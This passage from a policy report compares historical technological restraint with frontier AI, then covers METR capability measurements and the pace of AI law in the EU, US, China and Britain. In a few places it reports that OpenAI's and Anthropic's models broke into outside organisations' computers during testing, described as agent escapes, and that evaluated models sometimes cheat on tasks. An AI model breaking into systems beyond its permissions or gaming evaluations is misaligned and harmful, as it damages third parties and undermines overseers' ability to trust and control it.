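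Progress then stalled. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the evidence and largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. DuPont endorsed international limits in 1986, and in September 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required those countries to phase out CFCs completely by 1996.

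Historians still argue about why DuPont changed its mind. The science had become harder to dispute, and the company expected stricter American rules, which an international agreement would extend to its European competitors. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it was well placed to sell the replacements. These were more expensive to make and had no market while CFCs stayed cheap and legal. The substitutes were therefore partly a result of the treaty, and regulators who had waited for good ones to go on sale might have waited indefinitely.

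The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it and paid poorer countries to switch away from CFCs. Scientists could also check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. Many of the first replacements are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments did not agree to cut the main group until 2016. The treaty is nonetheless working, and a 2022 United Nations assessment projected that the ozone layer would recover by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

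### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened for signature a treaty banning their development, production and stockpiling. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the Asilomar meeting. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, note that individual scientists organised the meeting, while states organised the treaty. A funder backed the scientists' rules, but the treaty provided for no inspectors.

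The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989, and Russia's president acknowledged it in 1992. Negotiators then spent years drafting a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001 because it thought the inspections would miss cheats and expose company secrets.

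The treaty probably deserves limited credit for American restraint as well. Nixon gave up biological weapons three years before it existed, when his advisers thought them unreliable and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. For AI, this is the most discouraging of the five cases, since an unverifiable agreement between rivals may restrain only the side that intended to stop anyway.

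### Technologies that people delayed or refused

Five cases are too few to show how common restraint is. Grace lists about ten technologies that she guesses have substantial economic value but have advanced much more slowly than they could have because of safety or ethical concerns. They include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food and geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate). She says American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

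Grace also argues that economic pressure is weaker than people assume, even when nobody is resisting it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial disease killed about 300,000 Americans a year. In that case people overlooked a valuable technology rather than choosing not to build it, whereas AI companies are not overlooking AI.

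Matthijs Maas describes a more varied set of cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, known as "death dust". A Soviet committee cancelled an early computer network resembling the internet. In England, investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. In the early 1990s the US defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year effort to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

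Some of Maas's explanations are open to doubt. He attributes the decline of early electric cars in America to customers who saw petrol cars as more masculine, although batteries' short range must have played a part. He accepts that motives are hard to separate, and that some projects ended because they looked unworkable or too expensive. But he thinks historians probably undercount restraint, since an unbuilt weapon leaves little trace and people later assume it would never have worked. Both points are reasonable, so long lists like his show that technologies are not always built, but not how often people give one up because of its dangers.

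Britain's attempt to keep the Industrial Revolution to itself is an important counterexample. From the 1780s to the 1840s, British law restricted the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), drawing on work by the historian David Jeremy, reports that smugglers frequently took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and that the government repealed the policy once it seemed futile. The best-known emigrant, Samuel Slater, left in 1789 and built cotton-spinning machinery in Rhode Island from memory.

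Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that it is very hard to hold back a technology that offers major economic gains. They later co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that calls full automation inevitable, so they now have a commercial interest in that conclusion. Their example is still a strong warning to any country that hopes to contain AI through export controls. It is less relevant to mutual restraint, because Britain wanted to keep using steam engines and spinning machines while denying them to its rivals, and those rivals had a strong reason to pay the smugglers.

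### Was there much money at stake?

A sceptic could accept all of these cases and reply that people hold back only when it costs them little. AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, has tried to collect evidence on this. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would mostly fall on others. By October 2023 it had investigated three, with rough estimates of the value lost in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*:

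- Geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of this century, but scientists and environmental groups have opposed the experiments that would have to come first.
- Some countries have given up nuclear power worth $1 billion to $10 billion a year, along with 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year that it could have saved.
- Vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, could have saved 100,000 to a million lives and $1 trillion to $10 trillion during the COVID-19 pandemic.

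These sums are huge, but none of the three cases shows a company turning down trillions of dollars that it could have kept, which is what the sceptic asks about. Most of the gain from geoengineering or a faster vaccine would go to the public, and companies could charge for only a small part of it. Ethics boards that refuse a challenge trial lose nothing themselves, but people would blame them if a volunteer died. Countries that rejected nuclear power could burn coal or gas instead.

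The five historical cases have a similar weakness, because in none of them did governance have to stop anyone from making large profits. Biological weapons made no profit, and embryo research made little. The CFC industry estimated that American equipment worth $135 billion depended on its products, but the cost of giving them up fell on users, and DuPont could sell those users substitutes. Recombinant DNA turned out to be worth a great deal, but Asilomar only delayed some of the work and set conditions on the rest.

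Medicines are a better counterexample. Drug companies expect very large profits from a successful drug, yet most rich countries make them spend years on trials before they can sell it. Grace points out that even COVID-19 vaccines went through the proper trials while people were dying. The companies can tolerate this because their rivals in the same market face the same rule. So governments can impose costly delays on a profitable industry, though they have been much less successful at making one give up its main product.

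This suggests that compulsory testing of AI before release has better precedents than a permanent ban. The comparison with drugs is imperfect because an AI company can profit from a model before selling it, by using it to write software or develop the next model, whereas an unapproved drug earns almost nothing. In a forum discussion of *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, one commenter argued that nuclear regulation won support partly because the economic benefits were hard to realise, whereas a developer can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later. If so, officials who restrict AI will have to take away benefits that people already enjoy.

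### Why organisations abandon AI systems

Organisations sometimes abandon AI projects. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 systems abandoned between 2016 and 2025. Ethical concerns contributed in 81 of these cases, most often concerns about discrimination or privacy. Protests and criticism from outsiders played a part in about half, and legal concerns in about 40%. But 85% of the systems were already in use, so most were abandoned only after people had complained about a working product.

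Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 people who worked on AI systems, and their answers were very different. They described 12 abandoned projects and five that they thought their organisations should have abandoned. Fourteen of these 17 projects had technical problems such as poor data, and nine lacked money, staff or other resources. Only three involved ethical concerns, and one involved legal concerns.

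The contrast probably reflects differences between the two sources more than anything about AI. A database of controversies naturally contains ethical disputes, while projects quietly abandoned for lack of data never reach the newspapers. The survey was also small, and the researchers recruited people through professional networks. Still, the answers fit the view that cost stops more projects than ethical concerns do. When Stanford University took down its language model Alpaca, a university spokesperson mentioned only the cost of running it, even though critics had accused the model of producing misinformation.

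Many abandoned systems also came back. After Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, it went on operating them in Pittsburgh. Several survey respondents expected their organisations to try again when they had more time or staff. In three cases, including an attempt to build a large language model in-house, the organisation had found it cheaper or easier to get the work done elsewhere. If customers give up their own models because a frontier developer's is cheaper, the number of abandoned projects can rise while frontier developers gain business.

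### The conditions for restraint

The table compares the five historical cases with frontier AI. The entries are rough judgements, and five cases cannot prove that any condition caused success.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA | Embryo research (UK) | Genome editing | CFCs | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | No, but one main funder | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, for now |
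| Visible harm | No | No | Only after the breach | Yes, from 1985 | Rarely | Partly |
| Substitutes | Safer methods | No | Embryo screening | Yes, in time | Nuclear weapons | Partly |
| Strong professional norms | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Modest forgone profit | Yes | Yes | So far | Yes, for producers | Yes | No |
| Compliance easy to check | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly |

The only condition all five cases share is that restraint meant giving up little profit, and frontier AI clearly does not meet it. The sceptic's objection is therefore largely right about outright refusal, though the rules on medicines show that governments can delay and test profitable products. Visible harm seems less important, since scientists restrained recombinant DNA research and Parliament restricted embryo research before anyone had been hurt. Officials can point to AI agents that have already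 broken into companies' computers, but legislators would not have to wait for a disaster before acting.

Few companies can currently train a frontier model. Erdil and Besiroglu think the computing power required makes AI easier to regulate than it seemed a decade earlier, but they expect regulation to get harder as algorithms improve. They cite an estimate, with wide margins of error, that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result in computer vision every nine months. Partly because of this trend, they think regulation may delay AI's economic impact but is unlikely to hold it back for decades.

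Writing in Verfassungsblog in 2022, Maas also doubted that his cases applied well to AI. Past projects were easier to cancel when they needed many years of work before yielding a profitable product, when one institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. He judged that these features were absent or weaker for AI. The most important difference here is that each generation of AI models brings in money that helps to pay for the next, whereas a government could cancel a nuclear-powered aircraft before it earned anything.

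Some uses of frontier AI have substitutes. A hospital can read scans with a narrow program instead of a general agent. But no narrow program would replace everything that AI companies hope to sell. DuPont's example suggests that a rule works better if the firms it restrains can profit from the alternative. A law requiring proof of safety might make that possible by giving an advantage to the first developer to build a safe model. Like the Montreal Protocol, it would have to apply to foreign competitors.

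AI researchers have a weaker professional structure than doctors or biologists. They don't need a licence that a professional body could revoke. Much frontier work also happens inside companies, so a public funder cannot discipline researchers as the NIH did. Governments could create similar leverage through the chips and electricity that developers need, or through large government contracts for AI services.

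The largest AI training sites need enormous amounts of power and equipment, so inspectors could find them fairly easily. They would find it harder to establish what a company was doing inside one, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. Biological weapons inspectors would have faced the same difficulty, because a factory that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax. Inspectors under an AI agreement would therefore need access to records and staff as well as buildings, and companies and governments would have to accept the loss of secrecy that the United States refused in 2001.

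## How fast AI develops and how fast law follows

AI researchers keep running measures of how fast the technology improves, which nobody did for petrol additives or refrigerants. Legislatures also date their actions, so it is possible to compare how fast AI and the law have moved over the same years.

### How METR measures progress

The most widely cited measure comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what advanced AI models can do. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. The usual rate is 50%. A horizon of two hours does not mean that the model works for two hours, because models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

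1. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.
2. The AI model attempts each task six times, with tools that let it run programs. Staff look for attempts in which it cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
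4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

The curve gives the model's chance of completing a task as 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 4-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 64-hour one. Its horizon therefore drops from 16 hours to 4 if a user needs an 80% success rate instead of 50%.

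Individual results are less regular than the curve. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, attempted a group of tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours. It always completed about a third, always failed another third, and completed the rest only some of the time.

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks also come with full instructions and have answers that a program can check. The people whose times METR records know nothing about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task would take a new recruit two hours, but a colleague who knew the software might need much less. Nearly all the tasks involve computing. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the idea to other fields, such as self-driving and operating a computer by mouse and keyboard, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons.

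### From minutes to a working week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used more tasks and put the doubling time at 196 days over the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Part of the apparent acceleration depends on which tasks are used. The earlier set gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, according to the forum post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*.

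The table shows METR's estimates for six leading models beside the state of the law when each came out.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | State of AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | EU lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | The EU's first bans had just taken effect |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | EU duties for general-purpose models had just begun, without enforcement |
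| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | California had passed SB 53, but it was not yet in force |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | SB 53 was in force |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | EU enforcement was still months away |

These figures have wide margins of error. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Adding tasks raised that estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes, and GPT-5's from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. The first four figures in the table date from before this correction. Errors of this size barely affect the growth from minutes to hours,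 but they could easily change a doubling time calculated over a single year.

By the spring of 2026, METR was also running out of long tasks. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The larger set had 31 long tasks, but METR had measured human times for only five. Once a model can complete many of the longest tasks, too few failures remain to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. METR therefore reported Claude Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least" 16 hours and warned that measurements above that level were unreliable.

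The pace of AI development has surprised people who study it professionally. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a time horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Her own forecasts for the year, made only a month earlier, already felt "much too conservative".

In November 2026 METR published results from a new set of tasks, which included much longer and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. Both figures come from a report in The Information, so they are less secure than the earlier ones.

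The models did worse when the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can mark the answers, but nobody has an automatic way to mark a choice of research topic.

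### How fast AI improves at real work

Companies have begun to publish figures on their own work, and these show much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026 the success rate of the company's AI agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If those estimates are right, the agents' 50% horizon for this work in October was roughly two hours, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

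In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do. He estimates that the horizon for real research tasks, meaning the length of task AI can complete with an 80% success rate, is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. These estimates are adjusted in the models' favour for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. METR-style projections are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam also says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied.

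One weakness of his comparison is that staff give their AI agents harder tasks as the agents improve, and tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty from month to month. But independent evidence supports his general point. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own everyday work, none met the standard it expects of an employee. Even so, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on one class of real task in seven months, which is fast compared with the pace of any legislature.

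AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but considered that share very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic employees had guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave those answers little weight because writing code faster doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

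Outsiders cannot check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic saying the report "is missing too much". Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration, whereas METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not. The disagreement matters for governance because money will eventually run short, while progress might keep getting faster if better models help to build better models.

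### The European Union

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, applied from February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025. But the Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026, more than five years after its proposal. The Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

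Debate and drafting took a little over three of those five years. The rest was a grace period that lawmakers chose to give companies and regulators. In July 2026, an amending law extended it for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, moving the deadline from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Lawmakers did this partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

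The new powers soon met a test. OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic admitted that its models had attacked three organisations. The Commission's response so far has had these steps:

- On 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model makers, as Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
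- On 11 September a spokesman said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers this the first time it had publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.
- In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins.
- In December it was planning formal proceedings against both companies, which it might open that month or in January, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

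The spokesman also claimed in September that the AI Act was "fully enforced". This was an exaggeration, because the high-risk duties had just been postponed and nobody had yet paid a fine over a general-purpose model. Constantin's (2026) *‘AI must remain under human direction’* reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the break-ins, since the models were still in testing. A Commission official answered that the Act does not apply during a test but does if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If a court disagreed, the EU's new law would not cover the most alarming incident so far.

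EU lawmakers moved faster on a narrower problem. In the winter of 2025–26, people used X's chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised pictures of real women and children. The July amendment banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without consent, effective 2 December 2026. Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban came less than a year after the Grok scandal, but about seven years after DeepNude, a 2019 app that "undressed" photographs of women.

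### The United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. Congress has passed narrower laws, such as the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which requires websites to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a complaint. States have done more. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA, which wants a single national rulebook, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Much of the following sequence comes from that article and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

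- **July 2025:** The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **September 2025:** California enacted SB 53, in force from January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.
- **December 2025:** President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" ones from some broadband funds. The same month New York passed a law similar to California's, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.
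- **May 2026:** Colorado replaced its broad AI Act of 2024 with a weaker law based on notices to consumers, before the original had taken effect.
- **June 2026:** The Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic's new models, and lifted them within weeks.
- **July 2026:** Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

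Illinois has also passed AI laws, including an August 2025 ban on AI therapy, one of the chatbot uses that Currie and colleagues gave as an example of high risk.

State legislatures can act quickly. California's SB 53 went from introduction to signature in about nine months, although the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. Legislatures can also act early and then retreat, as Colorado's did, so a count of laws passed would overstate how much law is in force.

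The Commerce Department acted faster than any legislature because it needed no new law. Its order also shows why speed is a poor measure of good governance. An agency that can restrict one company in days can lift the restriction just as easily, and neither decision created a rule that other developers had to follow.

The main dispute in Congress is over whether federal law should override state laws. An early June draft of Obernolte and Trahan's bill would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill would also stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November, after elections that gave Democrats majorities in both houses, Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes,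 according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Members of Congress have also proposed compulsory "kill switches" for AI models and a ban on superintelligence. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports some support for such ideas in both parties but says divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. At a Washington panel on 1 December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to freezing state law for even three years, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

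### China and Britain

China regulated generative AI services within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Its internet regulator published draft rules in April 2023, and the final rules took effect on 15 August. Providers of public chatbots must pass a security assessment, register their algorithms and keep banned content out of the answers. The search company Baidu had shown its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after the rules were in force.

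This is a clear example of a binding rule that came before wide use. The government could act early partly because a single agency could write the rules without a legislative vote, and partly because that agency already controlled online content. The government also loosened the rules before finalizing them. The draft required training data to be accurate, while the final version required companies only to take effective measures to improve its accuracy, and exempted systems that the public cannot use.

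China's regulator has continued to write separate rules for each kind of AI product. Rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, and rules on chatbots that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026. China has no general AI law, and these rules deal mainly with content, fraud and user protection. Most of them would not cover a laboratory that trained a dangerous model for its own use, so the speed of China's rule-making is weak evidence of how well it governs the risks that frontier developers worry about.

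Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. After it won the July 2024 election, the King's Speech said the government would seek to establish suitable legislation, but more than two years later the government had not introduced a frontier AI bill. It has the parliamentary time and the majority to pass one, so the delay reflects what ministers want, and faster procedures would not shorten it.

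### Comparing the two speeds

GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, and EU enforcement began on 2 August 2026, almost 41 months later. A simple calculation shows how much the time horizon grew in between, if Claude Mythos Preview's figure stands for the end of the period:

- 16 hours is 960 minutes.
- 960 ÷ 3.5 is about 274.
- Eight doublings multiply a number by 256, so the horizon doubled slightly more than eight times.

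The horizon therefore grew at least 270-fold while the EU took one law from negotiation to its first day of enforcement. Over Fiefia's three years, the horizon would grow about 500-fold if it doubled every four months, but about 35-fold at the older rate of seven months. A modest change in the estimated doubling time therefore changes the result greatly.

The 270-fold figure is only an illustration. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is a lower bound at the edge of what METR could measure. The ratio would also be different at another success rate or on the messier tasks that OpenAI and Google describe. In addition, equal multiples are not equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from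 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the growth since GPT-4 took place in the easier range, between 2 and 30 minutes.

A longer horizon also doesn't make a model proportionally more dangerous, and the strength of law has no comparable unit, so nobody can say that EU law became, or should have become, 270 times as strong. A duty to assess a model's risks before release applies equally to a model with a horizon of five minutes or five days, just as a speed limit doesn't need rewriting each time cars get faster.

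Some rules go out of date as the technology improves. The FRONTIER Act, for example, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues assumed, then after two years a developer could match a model that needed 10²⁶ operations using about a ninth as many, and the law would not cover the new model.

Calendar time gives a fairer picture of the lawmakers. The next table counts from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

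| Place | First binding rules written for makers of general-purpose AI | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| China | August 2023 | 8 |
| European Union | August 2025 (enforceable from August 2026) | 32 (44) |
| California | January 2026 | 37 |
| New York | January 2027 | 49 |
| United States, federal | None by December 2026 | Over 48 |
| Britain | None by December 2026 | Over 48 |

A lag of 32 months is short compared with the 50 years that leaded petrol was on sale before a broad American rule, or even the 18 years for social media in Europe. AI law looks slow mainly because AI improved so much in those months. The wide range in the table also suggests that technology alone doesn't determine the length of the lag, since all six governments faced much the same products at much the same time.

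### Whether law needs to keep up

Some legal scholars think it is a mistake to compare the speed of law with the speed of technology. Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian scholar of law and technology, argued in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) that technical change creates only four kinds of legal problem. A new activity may need its own rules, it may be unclear how old rules apply, old rules may cover too much or too little, or they may lose their purpose. Where none of these problems arises, the law has no reason to change, however fast the technology does. Frank Easterbrook's argument against special laws for each technology supports a similar conclusion. Liability, consumer, discrimination and data protection law all applied to AI companies before anyone wrote an AI act.

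Several cases support this view. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a claim under a 1967 American law that its software automatically rejected older job applicants. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion for downloading books from pirate libraries, far more than the $1 million maximum penalty for violating SB 53.

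Cases about chatbots and suicide give weaker support. After a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself in February 2024, his mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbot he had used heavily. A judge allowed the case to proceed in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. That month, a California law took effect that requires companion chatbots to respond safely to users who mention suicide. General law applied from the start, but the lawsuit reached a settlement no sooner than the new statute took effect, and the settlement left open whether a chatbot's maker is liable for such a death.

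All these harms had an identifiable victim who could complain to a court or an agency about a product in use. General law does less about unreleased models. American computer crime law generally requires a person who meant to gain access, and OpenAI's agents had no intentions that a criminal court would recognise when they broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI for negligence, but only after the break-in. If a developer uses a model internally to build its successor, there may be no customer for consumer law to protect and no injury for a court to assess, even if the work is creating a serious danger. A claim for damages is also of little use after a catastrophe that kills the people who might have sued.

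Bennett Moses's argument allows for new law in such cases, because she objects only to treating every technical advance as a reason to legislate. Her argument suggests that legislators can concentrate on what happens before a model is released and leave most everyday harms from AI to existing law, if courts and agencies have the staff to apply it. Few current rules cover the period before release, though California's SB 53 requires large developers to report to the state on catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Trahan's November outline would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build their successors.

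## Faster forms of governance and how they have performed

After a legislature passes an AI law, somebody has to decide which models the law covers, which tests developers must run and whether the results are good enough. Standards bodies, expert panels, agencies and private auditors can make many of these decisions without another legislative vote. Some have worked much faster than legislators, but others have been slower.

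### Technical standards

A technical standard sets out an agreed way of doing something, such as managing the risks of an AI system. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), experts from national standards bodies write a draft, collect comments, and revise it through several rounds of voting. Governments and large customers can then require companies to follow the finished standard.

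The experts who write standards know the subject better than most legislators, but they need broad agreement, which takes time. One ISO standard on AI risk management took four to five years. Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, called this far too long, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). By comparison, the EU drafted and passed its AI Act in a little over three years.

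The EU also left the details of the Act's rules for high-risk AI to standards bodies. Regulators will presume that a company complies with these rules if it follows official European standards. The Commission asked for the standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed the deadline. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations*, the missing standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities helped cause the postponement of the high-risk duties.

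Standards can be enforced without legislation. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021), Gary Marchant, the legal scholar who described the pacing problem, gives the example of stem cell research. Scientists need to publish, and leading journals require them to show that they followed agreed standards. Marchant and a colleague compiled 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure that they delivered what they promised. He still favours soft law because it is flexible and crosses borders, but he concedes that it is harder to make companies follow guidelines that reduce their profits. Frontier AI developers don't need a journal's approval to sell a model, so someone else would have to penalise them for ignoring standards.

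### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but leaves most of the detail to a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from over 1,000 companies, academics and others, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They started in autumn 2024 and finished on 10 July 2025. *European Commission Publishes GPAI Code of Practice* notes that the Act had set a deadline of 2 May. Although the code was late, it took about ten months, roughly a quarter of the time the Act had taken.

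Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while companies that refuse must show compliance another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

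Officials can also clarify the code without new legislation. At a meeting in July 2026, the Commission's AI Office told signatories that developers' risk assessments could include how people use a model after its release, according to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. It also limited "marginal risk" clauses to exceptional circumstances. These clauses let a developer argue that its model adds little to the danger that rivals' models already pose. If every developer could rely on that argument, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest.

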